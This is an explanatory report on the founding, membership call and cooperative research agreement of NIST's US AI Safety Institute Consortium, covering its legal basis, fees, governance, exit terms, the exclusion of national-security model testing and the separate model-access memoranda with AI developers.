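# The US AI Safety Institute Consortium: its founding, its membership agreement and its members

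## Background: NIST, the 2023 executive order and cooperative research agreements

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium is a group of companies, universities, civil-society organisations and public bodies that works with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, on ways to measure the safety of artificial intelligence. NIST announced the consortium in November 2023, launched it in February 2024 with more than 200 members, and renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026. To join, an organisation normally signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that federal law provides for joint research between government laboratories and outside parties. The agency's limited powers and the law on these contracts determine much of what NIST and the members could ask of each other.

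### NIST and its voluntary framework

Congress founded NIST in 1901 to fix what the agency calls a "second-rate measurement infrastructure" that lagged behind those of Britain and Germany (NIST, 2009). NIST still specializes in measurement, and its work bears on atomic clocks, computer chips, electronic health records and the power grid. AI is one of many subjects for its staff, which Fortune (2025) put at roughly 3,400 in February 2025.

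NIST does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards, according to *NIST*, a reference entry from IEEE, the engineers' professional association. It cannot order a company to test a model, hand over data or follow its advice, but it can publish guidance good enough that people choose to use it.

NIST's main guidance on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, released on 26 January 2023. Congress had directed NIST to develop it, and the work took 18 months. The first part discusses how an organisation can think about AI risks and lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system. The second part sorts practical work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify the context and the risks), measure (assess those risks) and manage (act on them). Governing applies to everything an organisation does about AI risk, while the other three apply to particular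 systems at particular stages. A companion "Playbook" suggests concrete actions, and NIST tells readers they may use as many or as few as they like.

In the framework, NIST told organisations to measure AI risks, although there were few agreed ways of measuring them. It published a roadmap of further work alongside the framework. When it founded the consortium, it referred to that roadmap, saying that using the framework required specific improvements in the ability to evaluate AI systems.

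### What the executive order asked for

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. The order assigned tasks to most of the federal government. The table lists the main tasks for NIST, as set out in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the Federal Register, with due dates counted from the day of signing.

| Due | Task |
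|---|---|
| 27 April 2024 (180 days) | Start working with industry on how sellers of synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids should screen orders for dangerous sequences |
| 26 June 2024 (240 days) | Report on ways to label, detect and trace the origin of AI-generated content |
| 26 July 2024 (270 days) | Write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI |
| 26 July 2024 | Write a companion to NIST's guidance on secure software development, covering generative AI and the most capable models |
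| 26 July 2024 | Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially harmful ones |
| 26 July 2024 | Set guidelines for red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws) and help make testing environments available |
| 26 July 2024 | Plan how the US will promote AI standards abroad |
| 29 October 2024 (365 days) | Write guidelines for judging differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a dataset's users can learn about any one person |
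| 90 days after separate White House guidance to agencies | Develop tools to help federal agencies manage the risks of their own AI |

The order assigned the content report and the standards plan to the Secretary of Commerce and did not name NIST for either, but NIST drafted both.

None of this gave NIST power over companies. The order instead told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. Until the Secretary set other conditions, companies would have to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and on some smaller models trained mainly on biological data. The Department of Commerce gave this job to another of its agencies, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which was to use the Defense Production Act, a law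 on industrial production for national defence.

Companies had to report, among other things, the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework into guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, and called for officials to take steps towards making some or all of those guidelines mandatory. A NIST document could therefore gain legal force, but only through another part of government. This is one reason a company might have wanted to help write it.

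### The AI Safety Institute and the need for outsiders

The order's tasks for NIST did not mention a new institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced one two days later, on 1 November 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. NIST would house the US AI Safety Institute, which would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute would support the department's duties under the order and work with its newly announced British counterpart.

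President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records, and a further White House order told officials to review everything that agencies had done under it. Executive Order 14110 had not created the institute, so revoking it did not abolish the institute, as Fortune pointed out a month later. The consortium also had a legal basis separate from the order, since its founding notice cites only statutes as its legal authority, although it gives the order as a main reason for the work.

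From the start, the department said it would need help. Reuters' *US to launch its own AI Safety Institute* quotes Raimondo telling the summit, "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up." The next day, NIST (2023) wrote that it would "rely heavily" on industry and other stakeholders to carry out the order, and described the consortium as a core element of the institute. The founding notice in the Federal Register, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), states more directly that NIST wanted the members' "additional resources and capabilities" to meet the order's requirements.

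NIST had several reasons to work with outside organisations. Most of the tasks the order gave it were due within nine months. The order made implementation subject to available appropriations, so NIST could not count on new money. The most capable models, and many of the people who understood them, were inside private companies that NIST had no power to inspect. Voluntary guidance also works better if its intended users have helped to shape it. NIST had already learned this with the AI Risk Management Framework, which drew about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations.

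NIST completed most of the work the executive order assigned to it. Axios (2024) reported that agencies had met all their deadlines for 26 July 2024, and that NIST's generative AI guidance was among the results. NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024), a one-page summary from that October, lists a companion document on generative AI covering 12 risks, another on secure software, a global standards plan, and drafts on privacy and on the misuse of powerful models. The summary credits "extensive public engagement" but does not name the consortium, so it is weak evidence of how much the consortium's members contributed.

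Anyone can comment on a NIST draft without a contract. But in joint research, where a company might lend a model or a university its staff, both sides will want to know who pays, who owns any invention, and whether a journalist or competitor could obtain the company's secrets through a public-records request. NIST usually settles these points with a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

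### What a CRADA is

The governing law is section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 1986. It defines a CRADA as an agreement between one or more federal laboratories and one or more non-federal parties to carry out specified research or development that fits the laboratory's mission. The laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property and other resources, but it may not give money to a non-federal partner. The partner may contribute any of these resources as well as money.

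Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), money can go from the partner to the federal laboratory but not the other way. A university that assigns two researchers to a CRADA project must therefore pay their salaries from other funds. The laboratory may accept a partner's funds and even use them to hire people, which allows a consortium to charge its members a fee.

The ban on payment also most plainly separates a CRADA from the government's other agreements. Under a procurement contract, the government pays for goods or services for its own use. Under a grant, it pays to support work that serves a public purpose. A cooperative agreement, despite its similar name to a CRADA, is much like a grant, except that the agency takes a substantial part in the work. The statute distinguishes CRADAs from these agreements, and a standard Energy Department clause, Fermilab's *Technology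 Transfer Mission* (2024), explicitly excludes grants as well as procurement contracts and cooperative agreements. Signing a CRADA therefore does not mean that an organisation has won a federal award or sold anything to NIST.

Almost any organisation can sign a cooperative research agreement, including companies, universities, foundations, other non-profits, and state and local governments. The laboratory's director must give special consideration to small businesses, and preference to business units in the United States that agree to manufacture any resulting products substantially there. If a foreign company or government controls the partner, the director must also consider, as appropriate, whether that foreign government lets American organisations enter similar agreements.

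On inventions, the default rules depend on whose employee did the inventing:

- If only the partner's employees made the invention, the partner may keep it. In exchange the government normally gets a free, non-exclusive licence to use it for research and other government purposes.
- If a laboratory employee made the invention, alone or with the partner's staff, the laboratory must ensure that the partner has the option of an exclusive licence in a field of use agreed beforehand. The government keeps a free licence for itself here too, and in exceptional cases, such as an unmet health or safety need, it can make the partner license others.

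NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), a plain-language summary, describes the second rule as a "first option" to take a licence on reasonable commercial terms. Several partners cannot each hold an exclusive licence to the same invention, so when there is more than one partner, the statute requires only that their combined options equal what a single partner would have had. The consortium's agreement has its own invention rules.

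The statute also treats confidential information differently depending on whether the partner supplied it or the joint research produced it. The government may not disclose trade secrets or other confidential commercial or financial information that a partner gives the laboratory, and the statute sets no time limit on this protection. If the joint research produces information that would have been confidential had it come from the partner, the laboratory may withhold it for up to five years, including from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency can allow up to 30 years if the nature of the information, such as nuclear technology, could reasonably require it. NIST's summary applies the five-year limit to both kinds of information, but in the statute it covers only what the research produces. The difference matters to an AI developer deciding whether to show NIST an unpublished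 test result.

### One set of terms, many contracts

Each member of a NIST research consortium signs its own cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST, rather than one contract shared by all members. Members sign on the understanding that the others accept the same terms. A 2026 agreement for another NIST consortium includes a clause under which the same conditions bind every participant that can legally enter into a CRADA. NIST used this arrangement long before it turned to AI safety, and it lists CRADA consortia on plastics for solar panels, contactless fingerprint readers and quantum information science, among others.

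Suppose a consortium has three members: Alder, a company that trains large AI models; Birch, a university; and Cedar, a small non-profit that audits algorithms. Each has its own contract with NIST. The contracts have the same terms, apart from details such as the people assigned to the project and the description of what the member will contribute. Alder might offer access to a model, Birch a set of test questions, and Cedar one auditor's time. NIST can give Cedar laboratory space or help from its scientists, but it cannot pay the auditor.

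Suppose Birch never delivers its test questions. Birch made its promise to NIST, so NIST decides what to do about it. Alder has no contract with Birch to enforce, unless the two have signed one separately. If Cedar leaves, its own contract ends and the other two continue unchanged.

Alder's lawyers might instead want a softer liability clause. NIST can hardly grant this to Alder alone, since the arrangement depends on everyone having the same terms. Under the template that NIST uses at its cybersecurity centre, it may propose identical changes to every member, and all of them must adopt the changes. A large company can lobby for better terms, but if it gets them, so does the three-person non-profit. This gives NIST a good deal of control, because it writes the text and proposes the changes, and a member that dislikes the result can do little except decline to sign or leave.

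Some organisations cannot legally enter into a CRADA. The consortium's founding notice allowed NIST to admit them under a different type of agreement.

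## The call for members, November 2023 to January 2024

NIST opened the consortium to applicants on 2 November 2023 with a two-page notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. The notice covers who could apply, what applicants should offer and what members would work on. It omits the contract terms and the number of members NIST wanted, and describes how NIST would choose them in one sentence.

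### Who could apply

Any organisation could apply if it could contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST addressed the notice to non-profits, universities, other government agencies and technology companies. It set no minimum size and did not require applicants to be American. In NIST's announcement the same day, Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at the agency, invited every organisation with an interest in AI safety and something to contribute.

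NIST invited government agencies, but another federal agency cannot be the outside partner in a CRADA. NIST could, at its discretion, admit such bodies under a separate agreement, but it did not name any or describe the agreement. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, a federal health agency, probably joined this way. It appears on the first member list, which NIST (2024) published in February.

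### The letter of interest

Applicants sent a letter of interest by web form, email or post. Besides an address and a contact person, it had to answer three questions:

1. What role or roles would the organisation play in the consortium?
2. What specific expertise would it bring?
3. What products, services, data or other technical capabilities would it use in the work?

The application was undemanding. Cedar, the small auditing non-profit imagined in the previous section, could have offered to help design audits, named algorithmic fairness as its expertise and listed the test scripts it already used.

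NIST told applicants to leave out proprietary information and warned that it would not treat anything they sent as proprietary. The law protects trade secrets that a partner shares under a CRADA, but applicants did not have a CRADA yet. The warning would have made little difference to Cedar. Alder, the imaginary developer of large models, would have had to be vaguer, offering "access to models" without describing an unreleased one. The warning also limited what NIST could learn, since it had to choose members from applicants' general descriptions of themselves.

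NIST expected four kinds of contribution:

- technical expertise in at least one of 17 areas, from AI metrology (the science of measuring AI systems) and red-teaming to economic analysis and psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities and traits;
- models, data or products that could help show how to make AI systems safe and trustworthy;
- infrastructure for the consortium's projects;
- space and practical help for visiting researchers, workshops and conferences.

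Expertise alone was very probably enough, although the list, read literally, requires all four from every member, which a three-person non-profit could hardly supply. Elsewhere in the notice NIST wrote "expertise, products, data, and/or models", and Taylor spoke of "combinations" of these. NIST did not promise to use what a member offered, so a software company could join hoping to see its product in a government test environment and find that nobody needed it.

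### The nine tasks

The notice lists nine tasks for the consortium, which fall roughly into three groups.

**Testing AI systems.** Members were to develop benchmarks for AI capabilities, focusing on capabilities that could cause harm, and to make testing environments available. They were also to develop methods and skills for red-teaming and for privacy-preserving machine learning, which trains or uses models without exposing people's data.

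The broadest task was to develop guidelines, tools and best practices that could inform industry standards for building and releasing AI systems. Members would also work on the secure development of generative AI, including dual-use foundation models, and on tools for authenticating digital content.

**People and organisations around AI systems.** NIST wanted criteria for the skills that AI workers need, and research on how people make sense of AI in different settings. The last task concerned how the parties involved over an AI system's life depend on one another. For instance, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool relies on its maker, which may rely on another company's model.

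The first two groups follow the executive order closely. The third has no direct counterpart among the main tasks the order gave NIST, and is nearer to the agency's earlier work on the AI Risk Management Framework. The nine also leave out the order's work on screening purchases of synthetic DNA and on promoting American standards abroad. The consortium was therefore not just a means of carrying out the order, though NIST described the project as serving it.

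Testing environments appear twice, as a separate task and as part of secure development. NIST set no deadlines for the tasks and did not explain how it would divide them among the members.

### Dates that do not match

NIST published different dates for the call in different places.

| Date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | NIST publishes the notice and starts taking letters |
| 17 November 2023 | Workshop for prospective members |
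| 2 December 2023 | Deadline for letters in NIST's announcement |
| 4 December 2023 | Earliest start of the consortium's work, according to the notice |
| 15 December 2023 | Date on the template of the consortium's agreement |
| 15 January 2024 | NIST stops taking letters |

In the notice, NIST committed to accepting letters "on an ongoing basis" until it announced that selection was complete. The January closing date is consistent with that, but the announcement's deadline of 2 December is not. Anyone who read only the announcement would have thought the call closed six weeks before it did. The deadline probably came from counting 30 days from publication, which gives Saturday, 2 December 2023. The following Monday was 4 December.

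The January date comes from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), which the agency updated until 2025. The page gives the window's opening date as 2 November 2024, ten months after the window closed, which is plainly a misprint for 2023. *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (Crouse, 2024), a report for the trade site TechRepublic, gives the correct year.

The date on the agreement mattered more in practice, because anyone who applied in the first six weeks, more than half of the window, wrote before that version existed. Later applicants may not have seen it before applying either, because NIST had promised the template only to "qualifying applicants", which suggests that they would receive it after sending a letter. The notice also does not mention a fee, but VentureBeat reported at the launch that members owed $1,000 a year. A letter of interest was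 not a contract, and applicants who disliked the terms could decline to sign. The number of letters is therefore a poor measure of willingness to accept the agreement, though it does indicate interest in working with NIST on AI safety.

### The workshop of 17 November

NIST held its workshop for prospective members online and in the Commerce Department's auditorium in Washington. The agenda, NIST's *A USAISI Workshop* (2023), lists one morning of opening remarks, a panel and two 45-minute discussions, one on working groups and one on the resources the consortium would need. The panellists came from the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Carnegie Mellon University, which were all later on the first member list.

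The slides contain the most specific information about membership. In *A USAISI Workshop*, Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, and Taylor told the audience that "everyone signs the same" CRADA. They linked to an example that NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE (2022), had published in August 2022. The example shows the general form of such a contract, but not the research plan or fee for this consortium.

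Officials also told the audience how open the work would be, but their wording varied. In the notice, NIST had promised work that was "open and transparent". Tabassi and Taylor's slides offered an open approach "where possible". By contrast, the opening remarks, published as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop on Collaboration*, called members' data and models a critical part of the consortium and added that the solution to AI safety "cannot be secret". A company deciding whether to bring an unreleased model would have needed to know which statement to rely on, and only the contract could settle that.

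NIST proposed four working groups that morning, on generative AI, synthetic content, the evaluation of AI capabilities, and society and technology. By February it had formed five, according to NIST's *Minutes of the Wednesday, February 14, 2024 Webinar Meeting* (2024), a record of its outside advisory committee. The five included new groups on red-teaming and on "safety and security", but none on society and technology.

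The slides' discussion of membership ends with a request to send in a letter. Neither the slides nor the published opening remarks include a limit on the number of members or criteria for choosing between applicants.

### More than 600 letters for about 200 places

The call drew more than 600 letters, according to *NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT)*, slides by the agency's director (Locascio, 2024). They came from organisations around the world, according to the minutes of the same meeting. The consortium launched in early February, about three weeks after the window closed, with just over 200 members, or about one in three applicants.

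The notice's only selection rule was that NIST would choose participants who had submitted complete letters "on a first come, first served basis". This rule alone cannot explain the absence of some 400 applicants. NIST had announced no limit on places, so every organisation with a complete letter should eventually have been admitted. Incomplete letters are an unlikely explanation, because a letter had to contain little and NIST had offered to contact applicants if it had questions.

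NIST might have capped membership without announcing it, perhaps because its staff could manage only so many members. The first 200 or so complete letters would then have been accepted, and the rest would have waited. This fits with NIST telling earlier applicants on its FAQ page that they were still eligible, and with the consortium continuing to grow while NIST was refusing new letters. Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, reported more than 280 members that June. The extra 80 or so presumably came from the original applicants, which would bring the share accepted to nearly half.

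But NIST said on the same FAQ page that it would notify applicants when it had "selected or declined" them, and order of arrival alone would not be a reason to decline anyone. The notice also suggests that NIST meant to consider the substance of the letters. It planned to check whether they were responsive to the project's aims, and to start work once it had enough of them to cover "all the necessary components and capabilities". Complete letters from law firms alone would not have met that condition, however early they arrived. NIST did not publish how it would weigh coverage against order of arrival.

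The time needed to sign the agreement could explain much of the gap at the launch. Members had to sign it as well as send a letter, and the launch came less than eight weeks after the date on the template, with Christmas in between. A university or bank whose lawyers took until March to approve the agreement would have missed the first cohort even if NIST had accepted it in December.

The first member list does not show whether NIST admitted applicants in the order their letters arrived or favoured the most important developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are on it, but they could have been admitted under either approach, since companies with large policy teams may have applied early. The list also includes the New York Public Library and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company, so NIST probably did not rank applicants strictly by prominence in AI. Testing whether order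 of arrival decided membership would require the date each letter arrived, including letters from applicants who were not admitted.

NIST probably handled letters roughly in order, passed over some for their content, and announced a first cohort of organisations whose agreements were far enough along. If so, membership was weak evidence that NIST approved of an organisation's work, and absence was even weaker evidence of disapproval. Crouse noted that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, was absent, but did not report whether it had applied.

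In mid-December, while the call for members was open, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST to criticise a lack of transparency, VentureBeat reported, citing Politico. Their complaint was about research grants planned for the AI Safety Institute, for which NIST had announced no competition, and not about the choice of consortium members. Less was at stake in the consortium, because a CRADA cannot provide federal money to a member.

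When NIST called for members again in 2026, its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July said that the agency would screen and verify all applicants under internal procedures before inviting them to sign. The 2023 notice mentions no such step, though NIST may have taken it anyway.

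## The 2023 agreement: scope, control, fees and leaving

Organisations that NIST selected received a contract to sign, based on a template dated 15 December 2023. The contract runs until 15 January 2029, so a member that joined at the launch in February 2024 committed itself for almost five years unless it left early. Articles 2, 3 and 6 cover the consortium's purpose, the members' role and how they can leave. Appendix A contains the research plan, which describes the work.

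NIST also uses most of these terms in agreements unrelated to AI. Its 2026 agreement for a food-testing consortium and its agreement for laboratories that test dietary supplements have the same clauses on effort, final authority, exit, foreign control and amendment. The terms particular to the AI consortium, such as its working groups and its limit on national-security testing, are therefore better evidence of what NIST wanted from this project than the standard terms.

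### What members had to do

Article 2.1 sets out the consortium's purpose, which the Federal Register notice had already described as helping to establish "a new measurement science" for AI. This means techniques and metrics that are proven, work at scale and can be used together by different organisations. For example, two laboratories that run the same test on the same model should get comparable results. The consortium aimed to measure whether AI systems are safe, while whoever built the systems remained responsible for making them so.

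Under article 3.2, the parties carry out the research plan using "reasonable efforts", which means they must make a serious attempt but don't have to succeed. This standard is common in research contracts because nobody can guarantee a discovery. Suppose Birch, the imaginary university from the first section, offers 500 test questions, then loses its main researcher and delivers 300. Birch would be in breach if it had guaranteed 500, but under this standard it probably is not, provided that it tried to fill the gap. The same standard applies to NIST, so a member that pays its fee and sends its staff cannot demand a finished benchmark in return.

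Article 3.5 requires every member to make an intellectual contribution. Cedar, the three-person non-profit, could meet this requirement with its auditor's knowledge alone. On paper, a company must do more than pay the fee and keep its name on the list, but the requirement is hard to enforce because it is difficult to say how many comments on a draft amount to an intellectual contribution.

Under Article 3.6, each member is also expected to join at least one working group. The five initial groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. LF AI & Data, an open-source foundation, reported that people from its Generative AI Commons community had joined all five.

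Membership belongs to the organisation, but each contract also names the people who will do the work. Under NIST's 2026 guidance to members, the contract must name everyone who contributes, including people who take part informally or temporarily and people who help with the research without ever dealing with NIST or another member. A new person cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them. If Alder, the imaginary AI developer, wanted to send a new engineer to a red-teaming call, it would need to start the paperwork in advance. The food-testing agreement has a simpler procedure, in which the two sides exchange a short form that does not need the signature of someone with authority to bind the organisation.

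### Who decides

NIST runs the consortium through a Consortium Manager, who is a NIST official. Steering committees help plan and coordinate the research, but they only advise. Under articles 3.6 and 3.7, the manager has final authority over assignments and the consortium's decisions.

If every member of the red-teaming group wanted to start with image generators and the manager preferred chatbots, the group would start with chatbots. The members could argue, and they could put less effort into work they thought misguided, but the agreement gives them no vote that would bind NIST. Neither Cedar nor the largest AI company in the group would have any formal power over the outcome.

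In the food-testing consortium, NIST promises every member at least one representative on the steering committee, normally for a one-year term, but the manager still has the final say. The same guarantee would not have given members of the AI consortium the final say either, and a single committee on that model would have had more than 200 seats.

There is a good argument for NIST's control. Many members sell AI systems, and a benchmark can make a product look good or bad. If members decided by majority vote, companies could recruit allies and steer a test towards what their models already did well. Giving the final say to the manager, a public official, makes this harder. It also makes the consortium's independence from industry depend on that official. Because the manager works for an agency of the Commerce Department, the consortium has little independence from the government of the day.

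NIST probably had less influence than its formal authority suggests. It could not order a member to hand over data or assign its best researchers, and a member that disliked a project could do the minimum. Members with large staffs, unlike small ones, could also send people to every meeting and write the first drafts, and the manager could choose only among proposals that someone had time to write.

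### What the fee amounts to

Each member pays $1,000 a year. A member that signed in February 2024 paid on joining and owes another $1,000 each 15 January after that. Its fifth payment, in January 2028, will bring the total to $5,000. The agreement's last day, 15 January 2029, is also a payment date. Taken literally, the agreement requires a sixth payment that day, though it would be odd for NIST to collect it.

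The consortium had more than 200 members at launch, according to NIST's announcement, so fees would have brought in about $200,000 a year if all of them paid. By December 2024 it had more than 290, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, which would raise the total to about $290,000. Both totals are rough because members that joined under a different kind of agreement may have paid a different amount or nothing.

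These sums are small compared with the funding for NIST's work. Its budget for fiscal 2024 was $1.46 billion, Szakal (2024) told NIST's advisory committee in *NIST Budget Update*. NIST planned to move up to $10 million of that to the new AI Safety Institute, and the president's 2025 request included a further $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing.

| Amount | Fees from 290 members as a share of it |
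|---|---|
| $10 million set aside for the AI Safety Institute in 2024 | 2.9% |
| $47.7 million increase requested for AI in 2025 | 0.6% |
| $1.46 billion total NIST budget in 2024 | 0.02% |

The fee was probably meant to cover some of the administration, and perhaps to put off organisations that wanted only the publicity. $290,000 would pay for perhaps one or two researchers once overheads are included. The money would still have been useful to NIST, because Congress had cut the funds for its own research programmes from $890 million to $857 million that year, and the $10 million for the institute came out of the smaller figure. NIST does not always charge a fee, and the food-testing agreement lists none.

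Staff time probably cost most members more than the fee. If Cedar's auditor spends half a day a week on a working group and costs Cedar $400 a day, Cedar spends $10,400 a year on 26 days of work, about ten times the fee. NIST cannot reimburse any of it. A large company would hardly notice the expense, but a small non-profit might not be able to afford to join. This gave well-funded organisations an advantage even though everybody paid the same fee.

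### Eligibility and federal agencies

Members also complete eligibility certificates. The form in NIST's food-testing agreement shows what these usually involve. The organisation states whether it is incorporated in the United States, whether it manufactures there, whether a foreign government owns any of it and whether a foreign company controls it. It also declares any related federally funded research. If any of its eligibility answers change, it must tell NIST within 30 days.

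A foreign owner does not disqualify an applicant. The certificates tell NIST when the law's extra test for foreign-controlled partners comes into play.

Appendix B gives federal agencies more lenient terms. In the food-testing agreement, the corresponding appendix lets an agency leave immediately on written notice and exempts it from providing eligibility certificates and from promising, as other members do, to cover certain US government losses. Where there is a fee, NIST may accept equipment or services of equal value instead. Most of these changes are there because the agency and NIST are part of the same government, so it would make little sense for one department to cover another's losses or to certify that no foreign power controls it.

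The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the health agency on the first member list, may well have joined the AI consortium the way a federal agency joins the food-testing consortium, by signing the ordinary agreement with Appendix B attached. A CRADA may include more than one federal party as long as it also includes a non-federal one.

### Changing the terms

NIST can propose changes to the agreement under article 6.1. The procedure has four steps:

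1. NIST drafts an amendment, which may alter the general terms or the research plan.
2. It offers the amendment in identical form to every member that has signed a CRADA.
3. Each member decides whether to sign by the deadline that NIST sets.
4. NIST may immediately end the agreement of any member that has not signed in time.

A member is not bound by new terms unless it signs them, but it cannot keep the old ones if NIST insists on the change. Suppose Alder joined only for the red-teaming, and NIST removes it from the research plan. Alder can sign and stay without the red-teaming, or refuse and risk expulsion. It can ask NIST to reconsider, but it has no way under the article to propose its own version to the other members.

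The procedure keeps the terms uniform except while signatures are coming in, when some members are working under the new text and others under the old one. It doesn't cover members that joined under a different type of agreement, so NIST has to deal with them separately.

NIST's power to rewrite the research plan is the most important part of the article. Organisations joined in 2024 to work on particular subjects, but the agreement did not guarantee that those subjects would stay in the plan until 2029. NIST used this power in 2026, announcing that existing members had to sign an amendment accepting its changes to the consortium.

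### Leaving

Either side can end the agreement for any reason by giving 30 days' notice. Its term is almost five years, but a member that joined in February 2024 could have left by the end of March.

Members' freedom to leave on short notice also limits what NIST can do about one that contributes nothing. NIST can end the member's agreement, which cuts off its access to the working groups, but this would do little to deter a company that had already lost interest.

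Article 6.3 allows NIST to terminate a member's agreement immediately if control of the member passes to a foreign company or government, or from one foreign owner to another. If a Canadian company bought Alder, NIST could end Alder's agreement the same day. The clause would not apply if Alder had been Canadian-owned when it joined and had kept the same owner. NIST does not have to terminate, and presumably would not if the new owner came from a friendly country and the research was not sensitive. The clause complements the eligibility certificates, because the judgement NIST made when a member signed may no longer hold under a new owner.

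NIST can end any agreement with 30 days' notice, so it could remove a member that rejected an amendment or came under foreign control even without the articles that cover these cases. Those articles only let NIST act a month sooner. That could matter after a foreign takeover, because the new owner's staff might otherwise spend the month in the working groups, but it is mostly a convenience when a member refuses an amendment.

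A member that leaves still has some obligations. The agreement has separate rules on confidential information and inventions, and NIST is unlikely to have accepted rules that a member could avoid by resigning before publishing someone else's results.

### What members did not promise

No member promised to follow the consortium's guidelines. A company would not breach the agreement if it helped write a guide to red-teaming and then released a model without using it. At the consortium's first in-person meeting, in December 2024, members presented findings on a template for reporting how an organisation manages the risks of generative AI, and NIST described the template as voluntary.

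A critic could fairly object that this let companies take credit for working on safety without giving anything up. A defender could reply that a binding promise would have shrunk the consortium, perhaps drastically, because nobody knew in early 2024 what the guidelines would contain, and few lawyers would let a client agree to obey a document that did not exist yet. A binding promise would also have given companies a stronger reason to weaken the drafts. Both the objection and the reply seem right, so membership is poor evidence of how carefully a company builds its models.

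The agreement did not require members to give NIST access to their models before release. The notice had invited applicants to contribute models, but doing so was voluntary. NIST also could not use the consortium to delay a model's release if a test went badly.

### National-security testing and clause 4.6

Clause 4.6 excludes testing specific models for national-security risks from the consortium's work. This is awkward for a body with a working group on capability evaluations. One of the nine tasks in the notice was to develop benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, and many of the most serious, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, are national-security risks.

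The two can coexist if the consortium works on methods and others apply them to particular models. Suppose Birch wants to find out whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Within the consortium, Birch and other members could discuss which stages of the process stop most novices, which questions would reveal useful help, and how to score the answers. Running those questions on Alder's new model and reporting how much it helped would have to happen outside the consortium, because that would be a test of a specific model.

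The work members presented in December 2024 follows this pattern. It included research on the misuse of AI models in chemistry and biology, which NIST divided into capability assessment, threat modelling (working out who might do harm and how) and evaluation methodology. NIST reported ways to improve such evaluations but did not mention results for any named model.

Still, the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Researchers cannot tell whether a test works until they try it, and trying it on a real model produces a result about that model. They might use an old model, or substitute a harmless subject that requires similar skills, but a test that works on an old model may fail on a more capable one. The people who design the test also need to know how it performed, and if the results are secret, the consortium's members may keep working on a method without knowing where it fails.

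But NIST had good reasons for the clause. The consortium had promised open work and had more than 200 members, including competitors. A detailed finding that a certain model gives good advice on nerve agents would be useful to people who want to make them, and developers would be reluctant to hand over a model if their rivals might learn its weaknesses. The government later tested models under conditions that the consortium could not have provided. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, explains that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agency's agreements support testing in classified environments.

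Besides clause 4.6, there was another reason to keep access to particular systems out of the consortium agreement. Outside organisations submit AI systems for evaluation in NIST's ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme under a separate contract. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* covers the software, access credentials and AI-generated data that the provider hands over, and it does not cite the statute on CRADAs among its legal authorities.

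### Separate agreements for access to models

NIST gave the job of testing the most advanced models to the AI Safety Institute itself. In June 2024 the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, told NIST's advisory committee that the institute planned to build a government capacity to test these models directly, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security. Her slides listed the consortium as a source of support for the institute.

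On 29 August 2024 the institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding with it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart.

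Both companies already belonged to the consortium, as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024) pointed out at the time. They would not have needed the memoranda if the consortium agreement had already given the institute the access it wanted. FedScoop judged that the memoranda went further than the voluntary safety commitments 16 companies had made under the Biden administration, because the memoranda let the government review models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreements in a statement that SC Media quoted, and argued that such testing should happen at the national level.

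The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, whereas the consortium agreement was. By the end of August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a binding contract that did not require them to share unreleased models and a non-binding document under which they would share them. Neither document gave the government a right to a model that it could enforce in court.

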